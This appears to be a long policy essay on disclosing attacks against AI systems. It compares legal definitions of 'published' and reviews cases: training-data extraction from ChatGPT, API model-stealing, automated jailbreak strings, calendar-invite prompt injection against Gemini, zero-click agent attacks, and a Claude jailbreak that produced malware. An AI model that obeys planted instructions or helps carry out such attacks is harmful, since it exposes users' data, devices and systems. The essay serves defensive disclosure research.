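All four factors pointed towards publication, so the decision gives little guidance for cases in which they conflict. The court gave more help with ordinary talks in a footnote, where it said that a purely oral talk, with no slides or copies, is "without question not" a printed publication, and that slides shown briefly during a talk are not necessarily one either. It cited a 1981 ruling about slides that were on screen too briefly to teach a specialist how to make or use the invention. It also discussed a case in which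 as many as 500 specialists had heard a paper, which counted as a publication mainly because at least six copies were distributed.

### Patent law since 2004

Congress has since made it easier for a talk to count. For newer applications, an inventor also cannot patent anything that was "otherwise available to the public". According to USPTO's *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* (2013), part of the US patent office's manual for examiners, this wording lets examiners focus on whether the public could get the information rather than on its form. An oral presentation may now be enough, but inventors have a year after their own disclosure to apply.

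Another part of the manual, USPTO's *"Printed Publications" as Prior Art* (2024), explains that online videos and social media posts can be publications from the date someone posts them. Examiners consider privacy settings, how long the post was up and whether a search would find it. If a document was accessible, they do not have to prove that anyone read it. But a technical report on a university website did not count as published, because readers could browse the reports only by author or year and the keyword search was unreliable. Instructions for exploiting a model vulnerability might not count as published in patent law if they were on an equally obscure page, even though an attacker who found them could use them immediately.

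Courts have also paid close attention to confidentiality. In one case described in the USPTO's manual, about fifty organisations working on a military computer system had received reports about it. The reports were not public, because only people involved in the project could use the library that held them. By contrast, the law firm Finnegan describes a 2024 decision that a company's operating manuals were public, despite alleged confidentiality restrictions, because people could buy or request them. Whether outsiders could get the documents mattered more than how many people had read them. CERT/CC's embargoes work in a similar way.

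*Medtronic v. Barry* (2018) concerned a video and slides about spinal surgery that surgeons had seen at conferences. According to Mondaq's *CAFC Remands For Further Fact Finding On Public Accessibility*, the court only set aside a ruling that the material was not accessible enough. It told the patent office's appeal board to look again at the size and nature of the meetings, whether interested people could attend, and whether anyone expected the material to stay confidential. USPTO's description differs, saying that the court found the material publicly accessible.

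### The export definition of "published"

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technical information. Its rules do not apply to unclassified technology or software that counts as "published". Publication therefore frees an exporter from a restriction, whereas in patent law it can cause an inventor to lose a right.

Under the current definition in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, information is published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Unlimited distribution at a conference or similar event "generally accessible to the interested public" meets this definition. So does sending a manuscript or presentation to journal reviewers, or to the organisers of an open conference, "with the intention that such information will be made publicly available" if they accept it.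 A paper can therefore count as published when only reviewers have read it, although in vulnerability disclosure the same manuscript would still be confidential.

BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains what makes a conference open in a set of questions and answers. All technically qualified people must be eligible to attend, and they must be free to take notes or keep some other personal record. Organisers may charge a fee that reflects their costs. If places are limited, they may fill them in order of application or by relevant competence. In one example, an invitation-only scientific meeting allows notes but bans electronic and verbatim recordings, and BIS considers it open.

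BIS (2016) adopted the present definition in the final rule of the same name, which also records objections to it. One commenter called internet posting a "loophole" because the site could be obscure and the definition sets no minimum time for the information to stay up. BIS kept the wording, so an obscure page that might fail the patent test can pass this one. Another commenter noted that the definition does not cover information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and left such cases to other laws, so the definition is not much help with a leaked recipe.

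For a time, BIS also used the definition to decide which AI models to control. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes a January 2025 rule that restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) but exempted weights already "published". BIS formally rescinded that rule in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). According to Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5, under the same regulations, concerned foreign nationals' access to the model.

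Export law makes some private sharing riskier than publication. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirms that a finder can privately send an exploit to a foreign developer without a licence, even if neither of them plans to publish it. The rules also exempt information shared for "vulnerability disclosure", which they define as communication with the people responsible for fixing the product or coordinating the fix. But a finder might need a licence to send unpublished information about developing attack software to a foreign colleague with no such role, even though publishing the same information to everyone would not require one.

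Withholding the details of an attack can have a similar effect. In its 2016 answers, BIS says that if researchers remove results from a paper because of security concerns, the removed part becomes subject to the export rules. They may not need a licence to share it, and a jailbreak prompt may not be controlled technology at all. But this definition does not favour finders who show the kind of caution that Kaminsky and the MIT students did.

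### One slide at two events

Suppose a finder has a slide with a complete recipe for a prompt injection against an AI assistant. The finder shows it for 20 seconds at a closed meeting, where the organisers have invited engineers from a few companies and banned photographs. Later the finder shows it for 20 seconds on the main stage of a public conference, and the organisers post a film of the talk. These are the likely results:

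| Presentation | Patent law | Export rule | CERT/CC events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed meeting, photographs banned | Probably not published | Not published | None if everyone accepted an embargo; otherwise P, and arguably X |
| Filmed main-stage talk | Published, at the latest when the film goes online | Published, perhaps before the talk | P and X |

In patent law, the expertise of the engineers at the closed meeting favours treating the slide as published, but they see it for only 20 seconds, compared with three days in Klopfenstein. The ban on photographs gives the finder some reason to expect that nobody will copy the slide, but less than a promise of secrecy would, because the engineers can still take notes and talk about what they saw. A short recipe is easier to copy than a long one. At 240 words a minute, an engineer can read about 80 words in 20 seconds, which is enough for a short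 jailbreak or injection but not for a page of instructions. A court would probably decide that the slide was not published, though a one-sentence recipe would make the case closer.

The slide is also unpublished under the export rule, but the reason is that qualified outsiders could not attend the meeting. The ban on photographs is irrelevant. If the organisers had accepted applications from anyone with the right expertise and allowed notes, the meeting would have been open and the slide would have counted as published.

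For the main-stage talk, the film matters most in patent law. Showing the slide for twenty seconds might not make it a printed publication, but anyone watching the film can pause it and copy the slide. Under the newer wording, the talk may be enough even without the film. For export purposes, the slide counts as published by the time of the talk, and arguably from the day the finder sent it to the organisers. That could be months earlier, when almost nobody could have used it in an attack.

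Both tests treat the closed meeting more leniently than disclosure practice does, because under disclosure practice a ban on photographs does not replace an embargo that the engineers have accepted.

### Fixes and harm

Neither test depends on whether the developer has a fix, or even knows about the vulnerability. The main-stage slide is equally public whether the finder shows it a day before the fix or a year after, although the risk to users differs greatly.

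Patent law does consider how much an audience could do with what it learned. To rule out a patent by itself, a document must disclose every element of the invention and give a specialist enough guidance to make it. This standard is close to the definition of an attack recipe, so a demonstration that showed only the effect would usually not meet it. But examiners can also combine an incomplete disclosure with what specialists already knew to show that the invention was obvious. Flake's guess about the DNS flaw similarly combined hints with existing knowledge.

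None of the four Klopfenstein factors depends on the amount of harm, so a recipe that makes a chatbot swear can be as accessible as one that lets a stranger read users' email. The export definition accounts for danger only through exceptions for particular subjects, such as computer files that are ready to load into a machine to make a gun frame, which remain controlled even after someone posts them online. It has no comparable exception for attacks on AI systems. The temporary order in the MBTA case was closer to developers' concerns, because it restricted information that would materially help an attacker.

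## Two 2023 papers that published working attacks on chatbots

In 2023, researchers published two papers with enough detail for readers to attack the leading chatbots of the time. One team had warned the developer 90 days before publication, and the other had warned three developers a few days before. Anyone could download the papers, so both were public under every definition and test described so far, but how much the developers could repair before publication matters more. Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini worked on both papers, which suggests that the difference in notice had more to do with the attacks than with the researchers' views on disclosure. Developers have since replaced the models involved, but the problems the papers raised about fixes remain.

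### Extracting ChatGPT's training data

Language models memorise some of their training text, and a chatbot that repeats it may expose private information. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) showed that a very short prompt could make ChatGPT drop its usual conversational manner and print memorised text word for word. The prompt worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

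To show that the chatbot was copying this text and not inventing it, the team collected nine terabytes of public web text and counted an output as memorised only if it matched at least 50 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) in the collection. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages with $200 worth of queries. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's blog post, puts the total at several megabytes and estimates that they could have recovered about a gigabyte with a bigger budget.

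These counts are probably too low, because the collection held only part of the web. When the team searched by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 online, compared with 70 in their own collection. They also checked 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9% contained personal information the model had memorised, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Because the flaw breached confidentiality, it is easier to classify as a vulnerability than most jailbreaks are.

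Nasr found the prompt by accident on 11 July 2023, while working on attacks for another paper. The team did not understand what it was until 31 July, when they matched some of the output to a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August and published it 90 days later, on 28 November. They called this a standard period for the developer to address the problem, citing the policy of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers.

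By November the researchers believed publishing was safe. They wanted to draw attention to the weaknesses of chatbot training and to warn companies against using language models in privacy-sensitive products without "extreme safeguards". They also sent drafts to the creators of the downloadable models they had studied. As far as they could tell, the short prompt did not work on any other company's commercial model, so they did not have to coordinate a fix among competitors.

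According to Nasr and colleagues, several other researchers independently discovered the same trick in early August, and at least one posted about it on Twitter, weeks before OpenAI received the draft. None of them realised that the strange output was training data. This case fits poorly with CERT/CC's model, in which making an exploit public also makes the vulnerability public. People had apparently been discussing the trick openly for more than three months before anyone publicly explained why it was dangerous.

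The case also complicates the usual advice to show the effect of an attack and withhold the method. In August, some members of the public had the method but did not understand its effect. If the team had given a talk that month showing ChatGPT printing memorised text, with the prompt hidden, anyone who had seen the posts on Twitter might have worked out which prompt it was. A finder who plans to withhold a prompt needs to check whether people are already sharing it as a curiosity.

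### What OpenAI's fix changed

When the paper came out, 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reported that ChatGPT refused the request when the site's reporters tried the attack. But The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reported that its writer still got a result from a version of the same model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A model can be hosted on more than one service, so the fix on OpenAI's own service may not have reached every place where customers could use the model, though a single test by a journalist is thin evidence of this.

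In their blog post, the researchers distinguish between patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability. OpenAI could stop the known attack by filtering out such prompts or training the model to refuse them. Neither change would remove the memorised text from the model, and a completely different prompt might still extract it. Removing the text would probably have meant training a new model, which is a lot to expect within 90 days.

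The 90-day window was therefore long enough to protect users from people who copied the prompt from the paper, but not from someone who learned from the paper how much ChatGPT had memorised and looked for another way to extract it. The researchers accepted that risk. They argued that developers who see an exploit tend to make the smallest change that stops it, and that better defences depend on research into why the vulnerability exists.

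### A 2024 paper that waited for changes to the interface

Carlini, Nasr and others followed a similar timetable for their next attack, but this time the developers had something more definite to change. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an outsider could recover the final layer of some commercial models, a small part of the numerical parameters that companies keep secret. The attack used only ordinary queries through the developer's API, the interface that other software uses to send requests to a model. Recovering the whole layer cost less than $20 for two of OpenAI's smaller models, and the researchers estimated that it would cost less than $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

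According to the team's blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working version in November and notified developers in December. Google changed its API after the 90-day period, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out later that month. It isn't clear how much longer the team would have waited if OpenAI had not acted.

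They notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several popular ones that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. OpenAI gave them permission before they extracted any parameters from its models, and later confirmed their figure for the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's layers. The team then deleted the data and, under their agreement with OpenAI, left the figure out of the paper. Other finders may struggle to match this degree of cooperation, because the team included employees of both Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

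The attack depended on two optional features of the API, and both companies restricted queries that used them together. Developers that had never offered one of the features, including Anthropic, were not vulnerable. The restriction made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. It also affected the code that the team released. According to a description of that code on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, one tool could be used on OpenAI's API before 3 March, "but not anymore".

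Publication could wait for a fix because the developers controlled something the attack needed and could restrict it without retraining a model. The authors also seem to have lost little credit by waiting. According to TWIML AI's *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*, the paper won a best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). An idea from 2020 was still new in 2024, although academic researchers often worry that someone else will publish first, as happened when people raced to explain Kaminsky's DNS flaw.

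### An automated way to make jailbreaks

Zou, Wang and colleagues published the earlier paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, on Thursday 27 July 2023. They described an automated method for producing jailbreaks and released the code with the paper. The jailbreaks worked on chatbots from several companies. Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their methods "earlier in the week". The companies therefore had only a few days' notice.

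OpenAI thanked the researchers for disclosing the attacks, Anthropic told Metz that it was looking for ways to stop them, and Google promised to keep improving its safeguards. But not all the blocks were ready by the day of the release, when the programmer Simon Willison tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT. He wrote in a blog post titled *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that it "worked exactly as described".

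Zou and colleagues justified publishing their attacks by saying that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had appeared in earlier research, and that any dedicated team would eventually have found them. People were already sharing handmade jailbreaks widely, so the researchers thought releasing their own would do little extra harm "for the time being". They expected the risks to grow as companies built systems that act on a model's output without supervision, and hoped to make the danger clear before then.

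The argument about handmade jailbreaks was reasonable in 2023, when anyone who wanted a jailbreak could find one online. The argument that others would have found the method is weaker. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) acknowledges that most earlier attacks of this kind had failed against chatbots with safety training. A dedicated team might well have found the method eventually, but the released code also helped people who could never have developed it themselves.

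Metz reported that the researchers published only some of their strings, to limit misuse. This left people who could not run the code without a ready supply to copy and paste, but anyone who could run it was able to make more.

### Why blocking a string leaves the method working

A jailbreak string is a fixed piece of text, so a developer who has seen it can filter for it or train the model to refuse requests that contain it. A method for producing such strings can still generate new ones after the developer blocks the known ones. J. Zico Kolter, one of the paper's authors, told Metz that people could create as many of these attacks as they wanted in a short time and that there was "no obvious solution".

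Knight (2023) reported in WIRED that the three companies had each blocked the exploits described in the paper, but that none had worked out how to block such attacks in general. Kolter then sent WIRED some new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and said that he and his colleagues had thousands of them.

How CERT/CC's events apply depends on what counts as the vulnerability. If it is a model's response to one published string, the developers had a fix ready and deployed within weeks. If it is the model's susceptibility to the whole method, the case stood at VfdPXa from the day of the release, meaning that the developers and the public knew about the weakness, the exploit was public, and nobody could fix it. A developer could truthfully say it had fixed the attack in the paper while its chatbot remained vulnerable to the method that produced it. Lynn's talk had left Cisco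 in a similar position in 2005, with a patch for one vulnerability but not for the design weaknesses that made others easier to exploit.

A longer disclosure window would have helped with the strings, and a few more weeks would probably have been enough to block the one that Willison tried. A defence against the method was much less likely, even in 90 days. According to Metz, experts had spent nearly a decade trying and failing to stop similar attacks on image recognition systems. When no fix is in sight, a standard waiting period does not settle whether the finder should publish at all.

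*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a 2024 follow-up, describes the method as one of the most popular automated jailbreaks. Finding new methods has since become easier to automate. Gwern's *‘adversarial examples’ directory* lists a 2026 paper by Panfilov and colleagues in which automated research discovered state-of-the-art attack algorithms. If AI systems can now find such methods by themselves, withholding one may keep it from attackers for less time than it would have in 2023.

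Even an attack devised by hand can survive a narrow fix. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes a prompt injection that researchers at the security firm Radware used to extract a user's data from ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked it by restricting one of the assistant's abilities. The researchers made a small revision that complied with the restriction, and the attack worked again. They could do this without an automated method because they understood why the original had worked.

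In a talk, explaining how someone found an attack prompt may be more dangerous than showing the prompt. The prompt may stop working within days if the developer sees it, but the explanation can stay useful to attackers through several rounds of fixes. The explanation is also what other researchers most need to build a better defence.

### What conferences require before submission

Researchers who submit an attack to an academic conference show it to reviewers months before the public sees it. The main security conferences have rules on when authors must tell the developer, but they mostly don't set a waiting period after that.

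The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has the firmest deadline for notifying developers. Its 2027 call for papers strongly recommends that authors do so before they submit. Those who have not must explain why, describe their plans, and notify the developer by the deadline for replying to reviewers. The chairs allow later notification only in exceptional situations. The rule covers software bugs and "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", which is broad enough to include a weakness in a chatbot.

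The USENIX Security Symposium has changed its approach from year to year. In its 2025 ethics guidelines, USENIX expected researchers to disclose a vulnerability as soon as they discovered it, unless they had strong reasons to delay. It reasoned that attackers may find the same vulnerability independently, so users remain at risk until it is disclosed. By that standard, Nasr and colleagues might have had to justify the 30 days between confirming their discovery and telling OpenAI, during which they wrote a draft. USENIX could reject a paper if its authors had told nobody about the vulnerability before submission and had no convincing argument for waiting.

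USENIX required every 2026 paper to include an ethics appendix, but its 2027 call for papers only encourages one. The 2027 call sets no deadline of its own for notifying developers and refers authors to the 2026 ethics guidelines for examples and advice. The template for the 2026 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) also refers authors to the 2026 USENIX policy and mentions responsible disclosure as a subject for the ethics section.

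Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, examined 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. They concluded that the conferences' ethics rules are inconsistent, and interviewees complained that the rules change every year. USENIX first required an ethics section for 2025 and rejected more than 20% of the papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. A finder therefore has to check the current call rather than rely on what an earlier paper did. In its 2025 guidelines, USENIX also warns authors not to assume that the ethical reasoning behind similar past work applies to their own. Anyone who wants to release an attack method today would have to show again that the extra harm is small, and could not simply cite Zou and colleagues.

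### Reviewers, preprints and code

Reviewers have to keep submissions confidential. IEEE committee members may share a paper only with outside reviewers whom the chairs have approved. USENIX reviewers may read papers only to evaluate them, although the chairs may show a submission to other conferences' chairs to check for duplicate submissions. These rules work much like an embargo, so submitting a paper should not by itself make a vulnerability public.

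Some reviewers work for companies whose products the papers attack. The 2027 IEEE committee, for instance, includes people from Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research. USENIX's conflict-of-interest rules cover a reviewer's ties to the authors but not employment at the affected company. The IEEE deadline at least limits how long such a reviewer has to stay silent, because the authors must normally tell the company before the review process ends.

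An attack can become public much more easily through a preprint. Both conferences let authors post a paper online and give talks about it during review, and USENIX expressly allows them to disclose vulnerabilities "to vendors or the public". The IEEE symposium asks authors not to advertise their results widely, and USENIX asks them to avoid publicity that seems designed to tell reviewers who wrote the paper. USENIX's restriction is meant to keep reviewing anonymous, not to give the developer time to prepare a fix, and an author can comply with it and still publish complete instructions for an attack.

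Authors who do not post a preprint often give developers more than 90 days' notice without intending to. Suppose a team tells a developer about an attack on 25 August 2026, the day papers are due for the first round of USENIX Security 2027. A 90-day window ends on 23 November, ten days before the team learns whether USENIX has accepted the paper. The final version is not due until 14 January 2027, and the team can ask USENIX to hold the paper back until the symposium opens on 11 August 2027, almost a year after the team told the developer.

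USENIX, however, expects authors to publish the code and data behind an accepted paper so that other researchers can check the results. For an attack paper, this can mean publishing a working exploit, but USENIX makes an exception for material that attackers could misuse. The 2026 call mentioned attack methods with no deployed defence, while the 2027 call refers more generally to "adversarial risk". Under the 2027 call, authors who use the exception should still show the material to reviewers if they can, and must explain in the paper why they cannot make it public.

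These rules apply only to papers submitted to the conferences that set them. Much of the research on attacking AI models goes to machine-learning conferences instead, as Carlini and colleagues' paper did. USENIX warns that it may reject machine-learning work that does not matter to the wider systems security community. Zou and colleagues released their paper, code and website directly to the public. A conference that objected could reject the paper, but the attack would already be public.

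## Live demonstrations of attacks on AI assistants, 2025 and 2026

When an AI assistant can read email, edit calendars and run code, researchers can show an audience attacks that do more than produce forbidden text. An attack can delete a meeting or open a window while people watch, which is convincing even if the presenter explains very little. Researchers gave several such demonstrations in 2025 and 2026, with notice to developers ranging from more than five months to possibly none.

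### The Gemini calendar invitation

The best-documented case is an attack on Gemini, Google's AI assistant. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) planted prompt injections in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. An attacker needed only the victim's email address. When the victim asked Gemini about upcoming meetings, it read the malicious invitation along with the others and followed the attacker's instructions as if the victim had written them.

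The researchers made Gemini insult the user, recommend an investment and delete calendar entries. They also made it open the windows and switch on the boiler and lights in an apartment. On Android phones, they could find the user's approximate location, start a Zoom call that streamed the user's video, and send meeting titles and an email's subject line to an outside server. They ran all the experiments on their own accounts.

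The abstract lists 14 demonstrated attacks, but the body of the paper supports fewer. For disinformation, the paper relies on an earlier blog post by another researcher, Johann Rehberger, who had planted false memories in Gemini. Part of the underlying weakness was therefore public before the paper came out. The paper presents phishing and a self-spreading worm as attacks that its other techniques would make possible.

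The paper includes a statement that Google sent the researchers, describing three main defences. Gemini now asks users to confirm sensitive actions, handles suspicious links more strictly, and uses classifiers to filter out injected instructions. Google says it reran the researchers' prompts with many variations and protected all users before the disclosure. It also calls the attack scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

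The confirmations are probably the strongest of these defences because, unlike a classifier, they don't depend on recognising the attack. They can stop an attack that has already fooled the model, provided the user reads the question before agreeing. The evidence that the defences work comes from Google's own tests, and the researchers did not report retesting them.

If Google's account is right, events up to publication followed the best order in CERT/CC's model. The paper includes the working prompts, so publishing it made the vulnerability and an exploit public at the same time, but after the repair.

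### How the authors rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their rating method from a car security standard. They scored each attack's impact on the user's money, daily life, safety and privacy, then combined the highest of the four scores with a score for likelihood. They rated opening the windows as critical, because someone could photograph the user at home, and switching on the boiler as high.

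The likelihood score averages six factors, each marked from 0 to 3. By the paper's definitions, a typical Gemini attack gets 3 for needing only a laptop, 2 for needing a computing graduate's skills, and 3 for being possible at any time. It also gets 2 for requiring the victim's email address, 3 for taking less than a day to prepare, and 2 for relying on something users do often. The average is 2.5, which rates as "very likely" because that category starts at 2.4.

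"Very likely" here means that an attack is easy to attempt. None of the six factors measures how often malicious invitations succeed.

The authors rated four of the 14 threats as critical, two as very high, four as high, three as medium and one as low. That puts 10 of 14, or 71%, at high or above, but the paper gives 73%, which would match 11 of 15. Thinkst's *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a listing for a later version of the talk at the CODE BLUE conference, gives the number of exploits as 15, so the paper's percentage may come from a longer list.

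The paper also estimates the risk that would remain under the defences it proposes, rather than those Google deployed, and rates no threat above medium. It assumes that an attacker would need specialist skills, a cluster of powerful processors and months of preparation. The likelihood score then falls to 7/6, or about 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One extra point on any factor would make the attacks "moderately likely" and return the worst of them to high risk. A small revision got Radware's attack past OpenAI's restriction, which is a reason to doubt that attackers would always need months.

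### Whether the conference date set the window

The researchers reported the attacks through Google's bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws, and separately asked Google employees they knew to pass the matter on. Google asked for 90 days and the researchers agreed. Conference Intel's *Invoking Gemini for Workspace Agents with a Simple Google Calendar Invite* (2025) lists their Black Hat talk on 6 August, the first day of the main programme. InfoconDB's *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) lists the 45-minute DEF CON talk on 10 August.

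| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February | The researchers send Google a report and videos | 0 |
| 6 March | They hold an online meeting with Google | 12 |
| 23 May | Google's 90 days end, counted from the report | 90 |
| 26 June | Google asks them to include its statement in the paper | 124 |
| 6 August | They speak at Black Hat | 165 |
| 10 August | They speak at DEF CON | 169 |

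Google therefore had 75 days more than it had asked for. In its statement, Google referred to "aggressive timelines" and said it sped up work already in progress to prepare for the coordinated disclosure, so the planned publication seems to have served as an internal deadline. Google did not date the individual fixes, so it is impossible to tell whether it would have been ready on 23 May. Its request probably set the minimum wait, with the actual disclosure date determined by the conference.

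This arrangement suited Google because the researchers had reported in February. If they had reported in early July, Google would have had about a month before the same conference. Conferences don't schedule talks around how long a repair takes, as the MIT students and the MBTA found in 2008, when the agency had ten days before the talk.

The talk may not have been the first publication either. Hackread's *New Promptware Attack Hijacks User's Gemini AI Via Google Calendar Invite* described the attacks before either talk took place, and directed readers to a technical blog post and seven videos from SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works. Conference Intel reports that WIRED and Ars Technica covered the research on the day of the Black Hat talk. An agreement to wait "until the talk" can therefore still allow the attacks to become public hours or days early, unless it also covers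 the speaker's press material.

### AgentFlayer and companies that saw nothing to fix

Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of the security company Zenity presented a set of attacks called AgentFlayer at the same Black Hat. Zenity (2025) listed ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Einstein and the coding tool Cursor among the targets, and SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* also listed Gemini. Several of the attacks were "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to do anything.

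According to Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, an attacker who knew only someone's email address could take over that person's ChatGPT sessions, access their Google Drive files and alter the assistant's memory. Another attack extracted customer records through Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own assistants. Zenity sells security for such products, so it has a commercial reason to list many targets, but it showed the attacks working.

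Google had accepted the Gemini report and asked for time. AllMind AI's *Zenity Labs Exposes Widespread "AgentFlayer" Vulnerabilities* reported that some companies responded to Zenity by patching the weaknesses, while others called the behaviour intended. This news aggregator's summary does not identify which companies gave which response.

A company that calls the behaviour intended is not preparing a fix, so the finder has none to wait for. More notice might have helped a company still working on a patch, but it would not have helped the customers of a company that had decided against one. The attack still works against those customers after the talk, which may be the first they hear of it. They can then at least switch off the feature or limit what the assistant can reach.

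When one session covers attacks on many products, the audience has more trouble telling which attacks still work, and a title such as "0Click Exploit Methods" does not distinguish them. The presentation date is also the same for every company, whether or not it has finished its repairs. Zenity used this format again in August 2026, when it presented zero-click attacks on AI browsers from five companies, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*.

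### Coding agents at Black Hat 2026

Elad Meged of Novee Security spoke at Black Hat in August 2026 about the official coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Companies run these agents in automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The agents read bug reports and comments from strangers, and the workflows often hold passwords and keys.

*Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reported that a single malicious bug report could compromise a workflow. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reported that Meged had stolen secrets from the three companies' own code repositories while the agents were on their default settings. This is closer to a real attack than a demonstration on a test account would be, and it is better evidence because it shows that the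 developers themselves had not configured their agents safely.

The weakness became public in stages. In April 2026 a separate team, Aonan Guan with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed similar prompt injections against GitHub agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. SecurityV0's *The Incident* (2026) describes that work. Meged first disclosed the weakness before the conference, and Witts reports that the talk added new technical details and a live demonstration.

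A public hint also appeared on 31 July, within a week of the talk, when Mitchell (2026) named the three companies in *Novee to reveal AI agent & Java flaws at Black Hat* and reported that the research concerned flaws in their official workflows that could expose secrets. Flake had less information when he guessed at Kaminsky's DNS flaw, and readers of the July notice could also look up the April research.

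By the CVE Program's definition, whatever Meged had already published in detail was public before the talk, so the talk is hard to treat as the moment of public disclosure. A vulnerability becomes public only once, but later disclosures can make it easier to exploit. The details Meged held back for the talk could still have given attackers information they lacked.

PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* links two CVE IDs to the Novee findings and reports that nobody had confirmed widespread attacks at the time of disclosure. According to SecurityV0, the April findings received no CVE IDs because the three companies handled them as product bugs.

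The difference may come from where the faults were. According to a Cloud Security Alliance note cited by PointGuard AI, the Novee failures involved the software that checks inputs and isolates the agent, as well as persuading the model. Vulnerabilities are conventionally found in such software, so a developer would find it harder to argue that the model had merely behaved badly. But the April attacks also had a clear security impact, because they exposed workflow secrets, so the companies' habits may explain the difference as much as the nature of the faults does.

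### Kevin Zwaan's jailbreak of Claude

Black Hat and DEF CON attract many security reporters, and the developers send staff, but a smaller event may have neither. Kevin Zwaan of the Dutch security company Q-Cyber presented a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at an industry meeting in The Hague. After the jailbreak, Claude wrote malware that it should have refused to produce. Techzine, a trade publication, described the jailbreak in January 2026.

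Before the article appeared, Techzine's writer had attended the meeting in The Hague and Zwaan had reported the jailbreak to Anthropic. The article describes that disclosure as recent and says he expected a fix fairly soon. It does not make clear whether Anthropic or the audience heard first, but readers learned of the jailbreak while Zwaan was still waiting for a fix.

Techzine also wrote that Zwaan had done the same to all the other major models, and that Claude had been the hardest to break. The article mentions a report to Anthropic but not to any other company. If the claim about the other models is right, the article publicly disclosed a weakness in several companies' products, and some of those companies may have learned of it from the press.

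Zwaan later told a dinner for government and technology executives that he had made a full disclosure and that Anthropic "completely ignored" him. Van der Hoeven reports this in *Dutch ethical hacker jailbreaks Anthropic AI*, along with evidence that the company had noticed. Yuri Bobbert, a professor at Antwerp Management School, said that people at Anthropic had told him about a hack from the Netherlands, and Zwaan said that Anthropic had shut down the version of Claude he had worked with. Anthropic could have acted on the report without answering it. That would help users but leave the finder with no agreed disclosure date and no reason to stay quiet.

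Zwaan said at the dinner that the model was 90% compliant, a number he had reached "in consultation with the model itself". A chatbot's estimate of its own compliance is poor evidence, especially when someone has just jailbroken it. He also said that he had cut the time for the jailbreak from eight hours to fifteen minutes. If true, this matters more, because it suggests that Anthropic's changes had not stopped him.

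The original conversation ran to about 19,000 words. An audience reading 240 words a minute would need 79 minutes to get through it, so nobody could have copied it from a slide. But Techzine outlined the approach, and a patient reader might manage to write a new conversation along the same lines. After the article, the public knew of the weakness. Whether it also had an attack recipe is debatable, and depends on how skilled CERT/CC's competent stranger is.

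### Calif's iPhone jailbreak

A demonstration from outside AI shows how much a presenter can hold back. On 16 October 2026, the security company Calif demonstrated a jailbreak on an iPhone 18 Pro at the Hexacon conference in Paris. A jailbreak removes Apple's restrictions on the device and gives the user full control of its operating system. Menow's *Un iPhone 18 Pro sous iOS 27.0.1 conserve son jailbreak après redémarrage* reported that the researchers restarted the phone, unlocked it with its normal code and then showed that they still had full control.

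The audience learned the phone's model and software version, and that the jailbreak survived a restart. Calif did not identify the vulnerabilities or explain how to combine them, so the demonstration gave attackers nothing to copy. A week later, Calif jailbroke the new iPhone Duo on the day Apple released it. That demonstration, which showed icons bouncing around the screen and an animated character, also gave attackers nothing to copy.

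On 26 October, ten days after the first demonstration, Apple released an update that fixed most of the flaws, according to Calif researcher Stefan Esser (iTnews, 2026). Apple probably did some of this work before the demonstration. Daily Pakistan's *iPhone Duo Hacked within Hours of Launch* reported that the update was already in testing on 25 October, and Esser had said before its release that it would fix most of the flaws.

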